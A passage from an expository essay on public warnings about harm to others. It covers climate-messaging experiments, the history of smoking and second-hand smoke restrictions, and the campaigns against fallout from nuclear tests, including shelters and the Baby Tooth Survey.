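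Salanié and Treich warn that people may go out too much if they overestimate how well a mask protects them. If masks mainly protect others, telling people so might therefore reduce infections even if it persuaded nobody else to wear one. A study that measured only mask-wearing would not detect this benefit.

### Opinions, sharing and trees

Climate change is a shared harm, so it is a harder test of people's concern for others than mask wearing, which also brings the wearer some benefit. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to do something about climate change, each designed to take about five minutes, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One made climate change feel closer in time and place, another described its consequences in frightening terms, and a third asked people to write a letter for a child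 to read in the future. A comparison group read a passage of literature.

Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share on social media a fact about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed.

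| Outcome | Average | Largest improvement over the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, from 0 to 100 | 85.7 | 2.3 points, from making it feel closer |
| Support for climate policies, from 0 to 100 | 72.2 | 2.6 points, from the letter |
| Willingness to share the fact | 57% | 12.1%, from the frightening message |
| Pages of the tree-planting task, from 0 to 8 | 5.2 | None |

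The messages had the largest effect on the easiest act, saying that one would share a post. The frightening message encouraged sharing the most, but it and three others seemed to reduce tree planting. This looks like good evidence that messages about a shared harm do more to change opinions and encourage easy acts than to encourage acts that take more effort.

However, the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for message length, five of the 11 approaches appeared to increase tree planting, although some still appeared to reduce it. About half of all participants completed all eight pages, so no message could have made them do more. The task also came last, after all the other questions.

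Belief and policy support also rose little, by less than three points at best, perhaps partly because both were already high. Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that governments may need to put "top-down" change first, since short messages seem to have a limited effect on what individuals do. This is reasonable, but the small effect on policy support suggests that messages like these won't do much to bring about new laws either.

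In the comparison group, which read only a literary passage, 53% of people completed all eight pages of a boring task to plant trees that would barely affect their own lives. That is hard to explain if people are wholly selfish. People who have agreed to take part in a study may feel that they ought to help, and the task took only minutes. Even so, many people seem willing to make a small effort for a shared benefit without any warning.

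A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), found that telling people about their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although other approaches were more effective. A footprint shows people how much they contribute to the harm, but gives them no reason to think the climate would be noticeably better if they stopped.

### Why listeners may discount the expert

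People may also find a warning about collective harm less believable because of what they think the expert giving it wants. In *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey (2026) model a group of people who each choose how much to pollute. Polluting benefits the polluter and harms everyone in the group. Only an expert knows how severe the harm is, and nobody else can check.

The expert cares about the total harm, while each person cares only about their own share of it, so the expert wants everyone to pollute less than they would choose to even if they knew the truth. People realise that the expert could achieve this by exaggerating. If the gap between the total harm and each person's share is large enough, they ignore the warning altogether.

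Suppose six people know the severity is between 1 and 10, with every level equally likely, so they expect 5.5. If the true severity is 1, an extra unit of pollution does 1 unit of harm to each person and 6 to the group. The expert would like each person to act as if their own share of the harm were 6, which is more than the 5.5 they expect. The gap is larger at higher severities. Because the expert wants people to be more worried than they are, whatever the true severity, people learn nothing from being told to worry.

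With a group of two, the expert would want both people to act as if the severity were 2 when it was 1. This is less than 5.5, so the expert would sometimes prefer to reassure them, and an alarming message could be informative. But if people already knew that the severity was between 1 and 3, they would expect 2, and even a group of two would ignore the expert.

Communication is therefore most likely to fail when there are many contributors, each bears little of the harm, and people are fairly certain how bad it is. Colo and Pommey think climate change meets all three conditions. They believe that climate scientists are telling the truth but that people discount what they say. They cite experiments and surveys in which people's trust in a source depended heavily on whether they thought it shared their interests.

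Taken literally, the model is too pessimistic. Scientists can lose their reputations by exaggerating, and rivals can check at least some of their work. The high average belief in climate change across 63 countries also suggests that people have not ignored the experts. But the model does help explain why better evidence may not persuade people who suspect an expert's motives, since they have a reason to doubt the evidence too.

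This weakness should matter less when the expert recommends a rule. If everybody in the model were alike and voted on one pollution limit for the group, each voter would want the limit that was best for the group, as the expert does. The expert would have no reason to exaggerate, and the voters would have no reason to suspect exaggeration. So people might believe a scientist who asked them to support a carbon tax but doubt the same scientist's plea to fly less.

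### When concern for others is enough

Most people seem to dislike endangering others. In the University of Copenhagen's *Prosociality predicts health behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues used real incentives to measure this. A large majority of participants were very reluctant to put other people at risk for their own gain, and those who cared more about others were more likely to keep their distance during the pandemic.

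This concern probably has more effect when people can picture who depends on them, as a nurse can with a patient. The giving experiment that the Becker Friedman Institute describes showed a similar pattern. The Facebook experiment also fits this idea because "loved ones" attracted more clicks than "your community", but the review by Grimani and colleagues found almost no difference in intentions. Grant and Hofmann suggest that a sign mentioning "the patient in this room" might work better than one about patients in general, but they did not test this.

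Ease matters too, as it did with aerosol sprays, and cleaning one's hands takes only a few seconds. People may also do more when they can see the result. Each page of the task paid for one tree, whereas nobody can identify the infections that hand cleaning prevents.

Professional duty may explain part of the response in Grant and Hofmann's hospital. Doctors and nurses train for years to protect patients, and their colleagues expect it of them, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how much people in general will do for strangers. Technicians, social workers and other support staff did not clean their hands more often with the "patients" sign, although they were already cleaning them 89% of the time.

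People often fail to take a precaution even when it is easy, their job requires it and the person at risk is in front of them. Staff in the veterans' hospitals still entered about half the rooms without cleaning their hands. The most famous improvement in hospital hygiene came from an order, which Grant and Hofmann recount. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis required staff at the Vienna General Hospital to wash their hands, and the death rate from childbed fever fell from 18.3% to 1.3%.

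## Smoking and second-hand smoke

Governments eventually restricted smoking because it endangered other people, the same reason Semmelweis could order his staff to wash their hands. But for years before that, they warned smokers mainly about the danger to themselves. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases in smokers. Strong evidence that it also harms people nearby came in the 1980s.

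The warning about smoking concerned personal harm. The warning about second-hand smoke concerned harm to others, but that harm was unusually local. A smoker can noticeably improve the air at the next table by putting out a cigarette, whereas a driver can't noticeably reduce smog by staying at home.

### The warning to smokers

Smoking in the United States has fallen far, but slowly. The share of adults who smoked cigarettes fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025, or about half a percentage point a year, according to *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026). Parents were much quicker to change how they put babies to sleep, but laying a baby on its back is far easier than giving up an addictive drug.

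WTOP's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all time low* (2026) lists the usual explanations for the decline in smoking: taxes, price rises, smoking bans, education campaigns and changes in what people find acceptable. Their effects are hard to separate because they overlapped. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, describes how the economist Kenneth Warner tried to separate them. He related cigarette sales per adult between 1947 and 1987 to prices and antismoking activity, then estimated what sales would have been if that activity had had no effect.

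Without antismoking publicity, Americans would have bought 79% more cigarettes per adult in 1987 at the prices they actually faced, and 89% more if prices had also stayed at their 1963 level after inflation. On these figures, publicity reduced smoking much more than rising prices did.

Cigarettes became cheaper after inflation for much of the 1970s, so prices could have done little to reduce smoking in those years, even if smokers responded to them. Warner's "publicity effect" also includes more than the effect of information. The chapter uses "antismoking campaign" to cover new knowledge, changing social norms and the movement for non-smokers' rights, so the 79% reflects all three.

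In a separate analysis, Warner and a colleague looked at how many people smoked in each generation. Smoking had been spreading quickly among women since the Second World War, and the researchers assumed this would have continued without the campaign.

| Group | Smoked in 1985 | Estimated share without the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Men born 1921–30 | 32% | 53% |
| Men born 1951–60 | 38% | 66% |
| Women born 1921–30 | 27% | 44% |
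| Women born 1951–60 | 32% | 54% |

Across all the generations studied, Warner estimated that without the antismoking campaign there would have been 91 million smokers in 1985 instead of 56 million. The gap is generally larger for younger people, perhaps because never starting is easier than quitting. These estimates depend on many assumptions, and the chapter recommends treating them only as a sign that the effect was probably large. But smoking rates did differ greatly between generations, peaking at 70% among men born in the 1920s and only 42% among those born in the 1950s.

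No single announcement had such a large effect. Most studies found that cigarette sales fell by about 3% to 8% in the year of a major event such as the 1964 report, and many found that sales soon recovered. As with arsenic, people seem to have needed repeated warnings.

Evidence on advertising limits is mixed. From 1967 to 1970, American broadcasters had to give airtime to antismoking messages to balance cigarette advertisements. In 1971 a ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio largely ended both. The economist Hamilton estimated that the advertisements had raised consumption by 95 cigarettes per adult a year, while the messages had lowered it by 531, so the ban would have increased smoking. Other researchers found no support for this, and several concluded that broadcast bans reduced smoking slightly. None of the studies could measure the effect of a generation growing up without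 cigarette commercials.

Many smokers tried to protect themselves without quitting. Filtered cigarettes grew from 1% of the market in 1952 to 38% in 1957, after the first widespread publicity about cancer. Low-tar brands grew from 4% in 1970 to 56% in 1981. Surveys in the 1970s found that many smokers thought some cigarettes posed little or no risk, but people who switch to weaker cigarettes tend to compensate for the lost nicotine. Some smokers might have quit if the companies had not offered what looked like a safer choice.

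The first warning therefore changed behaviour greatly while leaving adults free to smoke. It probably also led to some coercion, since states steadily raised cigarette taxes in the eight years after the 1964 report, but a tax is much milder than a rule against smoking.

### What the industry feared

Cigarette companies' internal documents show that they expected warnings about second-hand smoke to be more dangerous to them than warnings about harm to smokers themselves. *Lifting the smokescreen* (Diethelm and McKee, 2006) quotes the chairman of the British manufacturers' association, who wrote in 1975 that nobody had seriously disputed each person's right to decide whether to smoke. He expected that to change if campaigners could establish that smokers endangered the rest of the community, because "the use of compulsion against wickedness requires no great compunction."

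In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling company, surveyed 2,511 people for the Tobacco Institute, the American tobacco industry's trade association. Campaigners had already convinced smokers that cigarettes harmed them, and the industry feared that campaigners would soon convince non-smokers that other people's smoke harmed them too. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that Roper advised the industry to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that passive smoking was harmless.

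Companies followed this strategy for decades. They paid for scientific conferences that their lawyers controlled and attacked unwelcome studies. Notes from a 1988 meeting in London describe a plan for teams of scientists in several parts of the world to "keep the controversy alive". Philip Morris's vice-chairman said second-hand smoke was probably the greatest threat to the industry, because restrictions would give smokers fewer chances to smoke.

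These documents are better evidence of what the industry believed than its public statements are, because the people who wrote them did not expect outsiders to read them. They don't prove that the industry was right, but its executives had a lot of money at stake, and they thought information about harm to others was especially dangerous because it could lead to laws.

### From a complaint to a treaty

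The first restrictions on smoking in public came before the strongest evidence that second-hand smoke was harmful. In 1972 the Surgeon General reported that tobacco smoke could produce enough carbon monoxide to harm people exposed for long enough, especially those with heart or lung disease. By 1974 Utah, Nebraska and Connecticut had restricted smoking in public to some extent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Right Not to Smoke*. *Science, politics, and ideology in the campaign against environmental tobacco smoke* (Bayer and Colgrove, 2002) describes the evidence that activists used in the 1970s as suggestive and incomplete.

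Activists also needed people who could say that smoke was hurting them. One was Donna Shimp, who worked for the telephone company New Jersey Bell and became ill when her colleagues smoked. At work she wore a kind of gas mask designed for miners and lowered it only to speak to customers or answer the telephone, the historian Sarah Milov said in a talk reported by the National Archives. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking*, the company already banned smoking near sensitive telephone equipment, but not near its employees.

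Shimp sued, and in December 1976 a New Jersey court ordered the company to ban smoking in work areas. Tobacco Control Laws' *Shimp v. New Jersey Bell Tel. Co* (1976) notes that the evidence included a sworn statement from a former Surgeon General. The court had to decide only whether an employer was providing a safe place to work, not whether adults should smoke, and information about smoke became a reason to hold the company responsible.

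Shimp later advised businesses on smoking restrictions and told them that smokers cost more to insure, took too many breaks and were often ill. Milov told Marketplace (2019) that this argument was part of the movement's strategy. It gave employers a selfish reason to restrict smoking, even if they didn't care about non-smokers.

Local groups of non-smokers turned individual complaints into a campaign. California's Group Against Smoking Pollution, founded in 1976, became Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights in 1988 and helped local groups by drafting model laws. San Francisco passed a law in 1983 requiring private employers to satisfy any employee who asked for a smoke-free work area. *Support for Indoor Bans on Electronic Cigarettes among Current and Former Smokers* reports that more than 4,000 American municipalities have restricted smoking in public places since the movement began.

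Meanwhile the evidence became much stronger. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama found that non-smoking women married to smokers had about twice the usual risk of lung cancer. Later estimates were lower. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, thought passive smoking might raise a non-smoker's risk by 20% to 50%. The Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1986 that second-hand smoke causes disease, and Congress voted in 1989 to ban smoking on domestic flights.

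In 1992 the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen. Bero thinks the large number of comments from the tobacco industry probably delayed the assessment, though some of the criticisms were valid and improved it. In 1998 the industry persuaded a court to reject the assessment on procedural grounds, but the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Federal Court Ruling Upholding EPA* reports that a later ruling favoured the EPA. By then California and Delaware had passed comprehensive workplace laws.

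Ireland introduced a national ban on smoking in enclosed public places, and many countries soon followed. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty committed governments to protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces and public places. *Smoke-Free Laws and Direct Democracy Initiatives on Smoking Bans in Germany* quotes the treaty's statement that scientific evidence had "unequivocally established" the harm from this smoke, so the treaty put both the warning and the duty to act on it into international law.

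### Why victims made a difference

The argument that smoking harms others answered an objection to restrictions that evidence about smokers' own health could not. *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking* cites John Stuart Mill's principle that a government may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. On that view, even certainty that smoking kills smokers does not justify stopping them. *Evidence and argument in policymaking* describes American legislators making a similar distinction. One supporter of restrictions accepted that people had a right to smoke but questioned whether they could deny others a healthy place to be.

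The warning about second-hand smoke also gave non-smokers a selfish reason to support smoking bans, because they would get cleaner air and give up nothing. More than half of American adults were already non-smokers in 1965. In the smog example, by contrast, every driver who votes for a rule must also obey it.

Still, the campaign needed organisers, and most non-smokers would gain only a little from a ban, while people like Shimp would gain a great deal. Diethelm and McKee cite a 1972 estimate that 34 million Americans were sensitive to smoke because of existing medical conditions. Some of these people had a strong personal reason to spend their evenings campaigning. The British campaign against leaded petrol had no group whose members could feel or identify the harm so easily, and it depended on one rich backer.

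People harmed by second-hand smoke can also help enforce a law after it passes. Non-smokers can see and smell a violation and complain on the spot, whereas pedestrians can't tell how much lead is in a passing car's petrol. When smoking returned to casinos in 2021, workers formed a group to oppose it, according to Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights.

Organised victims did not always win quickly. Smokers responded by claiming rights of their own, according to an extract from Milov's book in Bunk. In New Zealand, almost half of the members of parliament who spoke about research on second-hand smoke between 2000 and 2005 denied or doubted the harm, though at least 90% of adults believed in it, according to *The use and misuse of health research by parliamentary politicians*. In New South Wales, the law protected the most exposed workers last. Bryan-Jones and Chapman (2006), in *Political dynamics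 promoting the incremental regulation of secondhand smoke*, found that bars, clubs and pubs were the last indoor public places in the state where people could legally smoke, and exposure there was higher than anywhere else outside the home.

Warnings about the harm smokers do to themselves probably helped warnings about second-hand smoke, because each smoker who quit to protect their own health was one fewer voter with something to lose from a ban. The Surgeon General's 1989 report describes three studies that linked smoking restrictions to lower cigarette sales, but none concluded that the restrictions caused the difference. One suggested that places with less demand for cigarettes were more likely to pass such laws.

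### What the laws changed

Scotland banned smoking in most enclosed public places in March 2006. Its health survey provides an objective measure of non-smokers' exposure to smoke after the ban, because researchers test their saliva for cotinine. The body makes cotinine from nicotine, and the level shows how much smoke a person has breathed in the past day or two.

Semple, Best and colleagues (2026), in *Twenty years on from smoke-free legislation in Scotland*, report that average cotinine among non-smoking adults fell by 95.7% between 1998 and 2024. The share with no detectable cotinine rose from 12.5% to 77.6%. Exposure was already falling before the ban, but on a logarithmic scale it fell more than twice as steeply from 2006 to 2012. Exposure has barely changed since then. The survey collected saliva only twice before the ban, in 1998 and 2003, so the earlier trend is uncertain.

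A comparison soon after the ban makes it more likely that the law was responsible. *Recent Contributions of Air- and Biomarkers to the Control of Secondhand Smoke* reports that within a year, cotinine fell by 49% among non-smokers who lived in non-smoking households, but by only 16% among those who lived with smokers, a drop that could have been chance. One would expect this if the ban cleaned the air in pubs and offices and left homes much as they were. It also suggests that smokers did not make up for the ban by smoking more at home.

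The effect on heart attacks is much less certain. Early studies often found large falls in hospital admissions soon after a ban, and *Acute Respiratory and Cardiovascular Admissions after a Public Smoking Ban in Geneva* cites a fall of 15% in the largest combined analysis. But a very large national study in England found a fall of only 2.4%. *Effects of Italian Smoking Regulation on Rates of Hospital Admission* found a fall of 4% in Italy and cites one of 8% in New York State. The fall in Geneva was about 10% but not statistically significant.

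According to the Italian study, most earlier research did not fully account for existing trends. If heart attacks were already becoming less common, a simple comparison of the years before and after a ban would overstate its effect. *The Effect of a Smoking Ban on Hospitalization Rates*, a Canadian study, lists other possible problems, including short follow-up periods and journals' tendency to publish striking results.

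But England, Italy and New York had made many workplaces smoke-free before their comprehensive bans, so these bans had less smoke to remove. A place that made all its workplaces smoke-free at once might well have had a bigger fall. The larger national studies are probably a better guide to a typical ban's effect, and they suggest a real but modest benefit. The evidence that the laws reduced exposure does not depend on this dispute.

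### Smoke at home

Many smokers also stopped smoking indoors at home, where the law did not require it. Semple and colleagues report that 75.2% of Scottish households were smoke-free in 2012 and 90.2% in 2024. The share of homes that allowed smoking indoors fell by about 60%, while the adult smoking rate fell by 44%, from 25% to 14%. The drop in smoking may therefore explain much of the change, but some remaining smokers had probably started going outside. These figures are self-reported, and people may be embarrassed to admit smoking around their children.

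For a parent, a warning about smoke at home is a personal-harm warning, because the parent's own child gets much of the protection. It is therefore not a clear counterexample to the claim that warnings about harm to others work mainly through institutions. In the decision model, a smoker also gives the welfare of partners and other relatives much more weight than that of strangers. Experiments with other kinds of appeal also suggest that people can care more when they know who depends on them.

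A household is also the kind of small group that Olson thought could manage without compulsion. If only one person in the house smokes, nearly all the smoke disappears when that person smokes outside, and the family can see the difference the same day. The family can also complain to the smoker the next morning, which strangers in a bar cannot do. Smoking outside is inconvenient but much easier than quitting.

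Even so, the law may have contributed to the change at home. Semple and colleagues think that the 2006 ban made smoking indoors less acceptable everywhere. The Scottish government also ran a campaign in 2014 urging smokers to "Take it Right Outside". *Concern about passive smoking and tobacco control policies in European countries* found that smokers worried more about harming others in countries with stricter tobacco policies. This pattern depended heavily on Britain and Ireland, and smokers' concern may have made strict policies easier to pass, rather than the policies causing the concern.

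Voluntary limits on smoking at home have also spread unevenly. In 2024, 21% of homes in the most deprived fifth of Scottish areas allowed smoking indoors, compared with 2% in the least deprived fifth. The relative gap had more than doubled since 2012. Officials have few ways to require smoke-free homes, since many of the policymakers interviewed for *Public, private and personal* thought a law against smoking at home would be impossible to pass or wrong in principle. Children exposed to smoke at home cannot vote or sue an employer, so institutions are under much less pressure to protect them.

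### Were the laws really about other people?

Bayer and Colgrove argue that American campaigners wanted smoking restrictions both to protect non-smokers and to reduce smoking by making it less acceptable. The campaigners stressed harm to others partly because American politics is hostile to laws that openly protect people from themselves.

Harm to others became a weaker reason for smoking bans as the bans moved outdoors. In *Banning Smoking In Parks And On Beaches*, Bayer and Bachynski counted bans covering 843 American parks and 150 beaches between 1993 and 2011. Supporters cited drifting smoke, litter and the bad example to children, but the two found the evidence for these harms "far from definitive". Bayer argued in Columbia Public Health's *Denormalizing Smoking* that officials should admit they wanted to help smokers quit. People who learn that officials have exaggerated a harm to strangers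 may be less likely to believe the next warning.

Evidence that a behaviour harms the person doing it can sometimes justify strong rules too, as seatbelt laws show. In March 2026 the British Parliament was considering a bill to stop shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born after 1 January 2009. The law would protect many people from second-hand smoke, but its most direct effect would be to stop people born after that date from becoming smokers. By March 2026 only 14% of Scottish adults smoked, and most of them could still buy cigarettes under the ban.

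## Fallout from nuclear tests

Ordinary people in the 1950s could not reduce nuclear fallout by changing their own behavior, as a smoker can by putting out a cigarette, because governments produced all of it. Fallout is the radioactive dust that comes down after a nuclear explosion. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hundreds of nuclear weapons in the open air. The heaviest dust landed within a day or so. Large hydrogen bombs also threw finer dust into the upper atmosphere, where winds spread it around the world before rain and snow brought it down over the following months and years.

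Warnings about fallout concerned collective harm, and only a few governments could remove the hazard. According to Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009), the chemist Linus Pauling estimated that each year of testing would probably kill about 15,000 people then living, through leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases. He assumed that even a tiny dose of radiation does some harm, which supporters of testing disputed.

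Spread across the 2.9 billion people then alive, 15,000 deaths is a risk of about one in 190,000 per person. Someone who halved their own exposure to a year's fallout would have reduced their risk of dying from it by only about one in 390,000. By the same estimate, governments could have saved thousands of lives by not testing for a year.

### Strontium-90 in milk

One of the most worrying substances in fallout was strontium-90, which is chemically similar to calcium. Plants take it up from the soil, cows eat the plants, and the strontium passes into their milk. The body stores it in bones and teeth, where its radiation can cause cancer. It takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Growing children are especially exposed because they are building new bone.

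Parents could give their children less milk, but this was a poor defence. According to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from the time, milk supplied only about half of the strontium-90 in people's diets. Children also need calcium, and vegetables and grain contain more strontium per unit of calcium than milk does, because a cow's body filters out much of the strontium it eats. A child who got calcium from those foods instead could end up with more strontium-90 in their bones.

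Powdered milk helped people avoid iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days and is almost gone after a couple of months in storage, but it did not help them avoid strontium-90.

### A shelter in the back garden

Home fallout shelters were meant for nuclear war, when they might protect a family for a few weeks. Nobody could live underground for years to avoid the fallout from tests. Still, both dangers came from the same weapons, and the American shelter campaign of 1961 was a large attempt to get people to protect themselves.

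The fallout-shelter craze of 1961 began with a speech on 25 July, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin. President Kennedy told Americans that families who escaped the blast and fire of a nuclear attack could still survive if they reached a shelter (Lott, 2008, *Shop Till You Drop?*). *Life* magazine then promised readers that they could be among the 97% who would survive if they followed its advice. The *Nation* called the shelter effort the greatest campaign of persuasion in the history of American public relations, according to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961*.

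The government offered practical help too. Kennedy asked Congress for $10 million for a plug-in home warning system, American Heritage reports. It would have given people about half an hour to reach a shelter. Congress voted more than $169 million for shelters that year, according to ORAU's *The History of Fallout Shelters in the United States*. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), a history of the shelter trade, says federal housing officials let families refinance their homes to pay for shelters costing up to $10,000.

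Americans bought an estimated 200,000 shelter kits in 1961 and 1962, or fewer than one for every 250 households. The number of shelters is uncertain, because some families built theirs in secret and others never managed to assemble their kits. About 600 shelter companies had filed for bankruptcy by the start of 1963.

People were curious about shelters but rarely bought them. James Cline, who managed a timber yard in Michigan, put a $725 shelter on display. More than 2,000 people looked at it in eight weeks, and one bought a kit. James Byrne, a plywood seller in Detroit, spent $20,000 on advertising and offered his salesmen $100 for each sale, but they sold none. He drove his display model around town during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when nuclear war seemed closer than ever, but found no buyer and eventually gave it away.

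Surveys also found people reluctant to build shelters. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 93% of Americans had no plans to build one, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Inside JFK's Secret Doomsday Bunker*. The Christian Science Monitor's *A house for Dr. Strangelove* describes a survey in Northampton in which many people were eager to protect themselves, but only one person in the sample had built a shelter.

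### Why private protection failed

The advice to build a shelter was a personal-harm warning but, as with radon, private benefit was not enough to make people act. Shelters were expensive and hard to build, and people in flats had nowhere to put one. The manufacturer told Byrne that two men could put up his model in two to four hours. His workers took ten, and then needed another ten to fill the walls and ceiling with sand.

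Many people also doubted that a shelter would save them. In terms of the decision model, someone could be certain that nuclear war would be terrible and still have a very low credence that a basement shelter would help. These doubts were reasonable, since two-thirds of American fallout shelters were close to likely targets, according to *Nuclear Fallout Shelters Were Never Going to Work*. Swindlers made things worse by selling unventilated shelters or posing as civil defence officials. Many of the people Gallup surveyed also said they did not want to live in a world ravaged by nuclear war.

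Contractors who did all the building had more success, at least for a while. One company in Orlando averaged two sales a day at $2,195 each after Kennedy's speech. So the work of building a shelter probably put off some families who wanted one and could have afforded it.

Other objections to shelters were moral. Families wondered whether they would have to shut their neighbours out, or even shoot them. One salesman recalled a man shouting at him that more shelters made somebody more likely to start a war. If the man was right, families who protected themselves increased the danger for everyone else.

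By late 1961 Kennedy's advisers had turned against home shelters. The government instead planned to mark and stock shelter spaces in existing public buildings, and to pay schools, hospitals and similar institutions up to $25 a space to build shelters for at least 50 people. This plan addressed the problems of cost and fairness collectively, but it did nothing to make war less likely.

### The inverted quarantine

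Andrew Szasz, a sociologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, thinks private protection can do political harm. An ordinary quarantine isolates a source of disease to protect everyone else. In what Szasz calls an "inverted quarantine", people treat their whole surroundings as dangerous and try to isolate themselves. In his 2006 working paper *A Sociological Critique of Bottled Water Consumption*, he describes someone who knows enough about environmental hazards to feel threatened, but buys protection instead of joining others to deal with the cause.

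Szasz argues that these purchases act as a political "anesthesia" because people who feel safe stop pressing for the hazard to be removed. UC Santa Cruz's *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2008) reports that he sees the shelter panic as a compelling example, along with bottled water and organic food. He also thinks the protection is often poor, so people may give up on a collective remedy and get very little in return.

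The shelters don't test this idea very well, because so few people bought one. According to Lott, Szasz believes that Americans' rejection of shelters led to several arms-control agreements. Supporting that claim would require evidence that shelter owners cared less about arms control than similar people without shelters, or that the wider rejection of shelters changed what governments did. That rejection first changed the type of shelter the government paid for.

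Lott, who reviewed Szasz's book, suggests that the Soviet Union may instead have been alarmed to see so many Americans preparing to shelter from a nuclear war. This seems unlikely, since so few had shelters. He objects more convincingly that health campaigns were urging people to use sunscreen to prevent skin cancer when governments restricted CFCs to protect the ozone layer. Self-protection therefore doesn't always prevent a collective remedy, though it might still make one harder to achieve.

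Later research on bottled water fits Szasz's idea but does not prove it. *The Profits of Distrust* (2022) found that Americans who drink bottled water are less likely to take part in politics, and that voting falls as bottled-water consumption rises. But the book's explanation begins with distrust of government. People who don't trust officials to provide clean water may buy bottled water and not vote for the same reason. L&S Magazine, which interviewed the political scientist Manny Teodoro about this research, also links distrust of public water to voting habits. If distrust causes both, getting people to stop drinking bottled water would not increase voting.

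An experiment can separate these explanations by giving protection to people at random. Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Adoption, Use, and Effects of Air Purifiers in Households*, planned to do this in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where the air is among the dirtiest in the world. In a pilot, they gave free air purifiers to about half of 41 households. They later asked people to rank air pollution against education, health care, jobs and care for the elderly as a government priority.

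Szasz's theory predicts that households with purifiers would give cleaner air a lower priority. In the pilot, they gave it a higher priority, by about a third of a standard deviation. But only 32 households gave usable answers, and the result is consistent with anything from a fall of a third of a standard deviation to a rise of one standard deviation. The pilot is therefore very weak evidence against the theory.

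A larger trial suggests that purifiers may not make people feel safe. Chowdhury, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Misbeliefs, Experience, and Technology Adoption*, recruited 1,008 households and gave more than 300 of them free purifiers worth about $150 each. Households that received only a purifier ran it for about half an hour a day, compared with about 100 minutes for those that also had a monitor showing how dirty their air was. People who leave a purifier off for most of the day probably don't rely on it much.

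People can evidently feel protected without buying anything. More than 70% of these households thought outdoor pollution was a serious problem, but the same share thought indoor pollution was not, although the air indoors was nearly as dirty.

*The persistence of air purifier non-adoption in Bangladeshi households* (Mattsson, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the same team, concludes that governments should cut pollution at its source. Yet after the researchers publicised their findings and briefed officials, Bangladesh cut import taxes on air purifiers from 74% to 47%. The information changed a rule, but the new rule made self-protection cheaper and did not address the pollution. Szasz worries about consumers who give up on collective remedies, and governments may be tempted to do the same.

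### Baby teeth and a petition

The campaign against nuclear tests asked governments to stop producing fallout. One of its best-known sources of evidence was the Baby Tooth Survey in St. Louis, Missouri. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of local scientists and other residents, started the survey in December 1958, and the physician Louise Zibold Reiss directed it, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

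Baby teeth absorb strontium-90 from fallout, along with calcium, as they form before birth and in infancy. Because the teeth fall out naturally several years later, researchers can use them to estimate how much strontium-90 a child absorbed early in life without taking a bone sample.

Volunteers handed out forms and asked parents for details about each child, and children who sent in a tooth received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that the US Public Health Service contributed money and Washington University's dental school did the laboratory work. By 1970 the survey had about 320,000 teeth. Roughly 100,000 of them were never used, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

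The survey found that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. This shows a large rise in exposure, but not how many children became ill, because the survey did not follow their health.

In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, signed by himself and 9,234 other scientists, according to papers at Oregon State University. Time reported that it eventually had 11,021 signatures from 49 countries, including more than 200 from the Soviet Union. The magazine also noted that Pauling had supported some Communist front organisations, which gave his opponents a reason to distrust his warning.

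Public opinion had started to change before the petition and the tooth survey. Gallup polls put American support for a test ban at about 20% in 1954 and 63% in 1957. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test landed on inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The two projects probably strengthened a concern that this accident had already made vivid.

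### Did the warnings bring about the treaty?

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) claims that the St. Louis study "ultimately persuaded" Kennedy to sign. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) make the weaker claim that the study played a role in the treaty's ratification.

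The weaker claim is more believable. The fifty-fold increase cannot have influenced Kennedy, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their baby teeth until about 1969. The survey's first results, published in 1961, covered children born in the early 1950s and showed a much smaller rise. According to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, researchers sent results to Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, but Kennedy was already seeking a test ban. The government also had its own measurements. Alvarez and Mangano describe how the Atomic Energy Commission collected human tissue from around the world in the 1950s to find out how much fallout people could safely tolerate.

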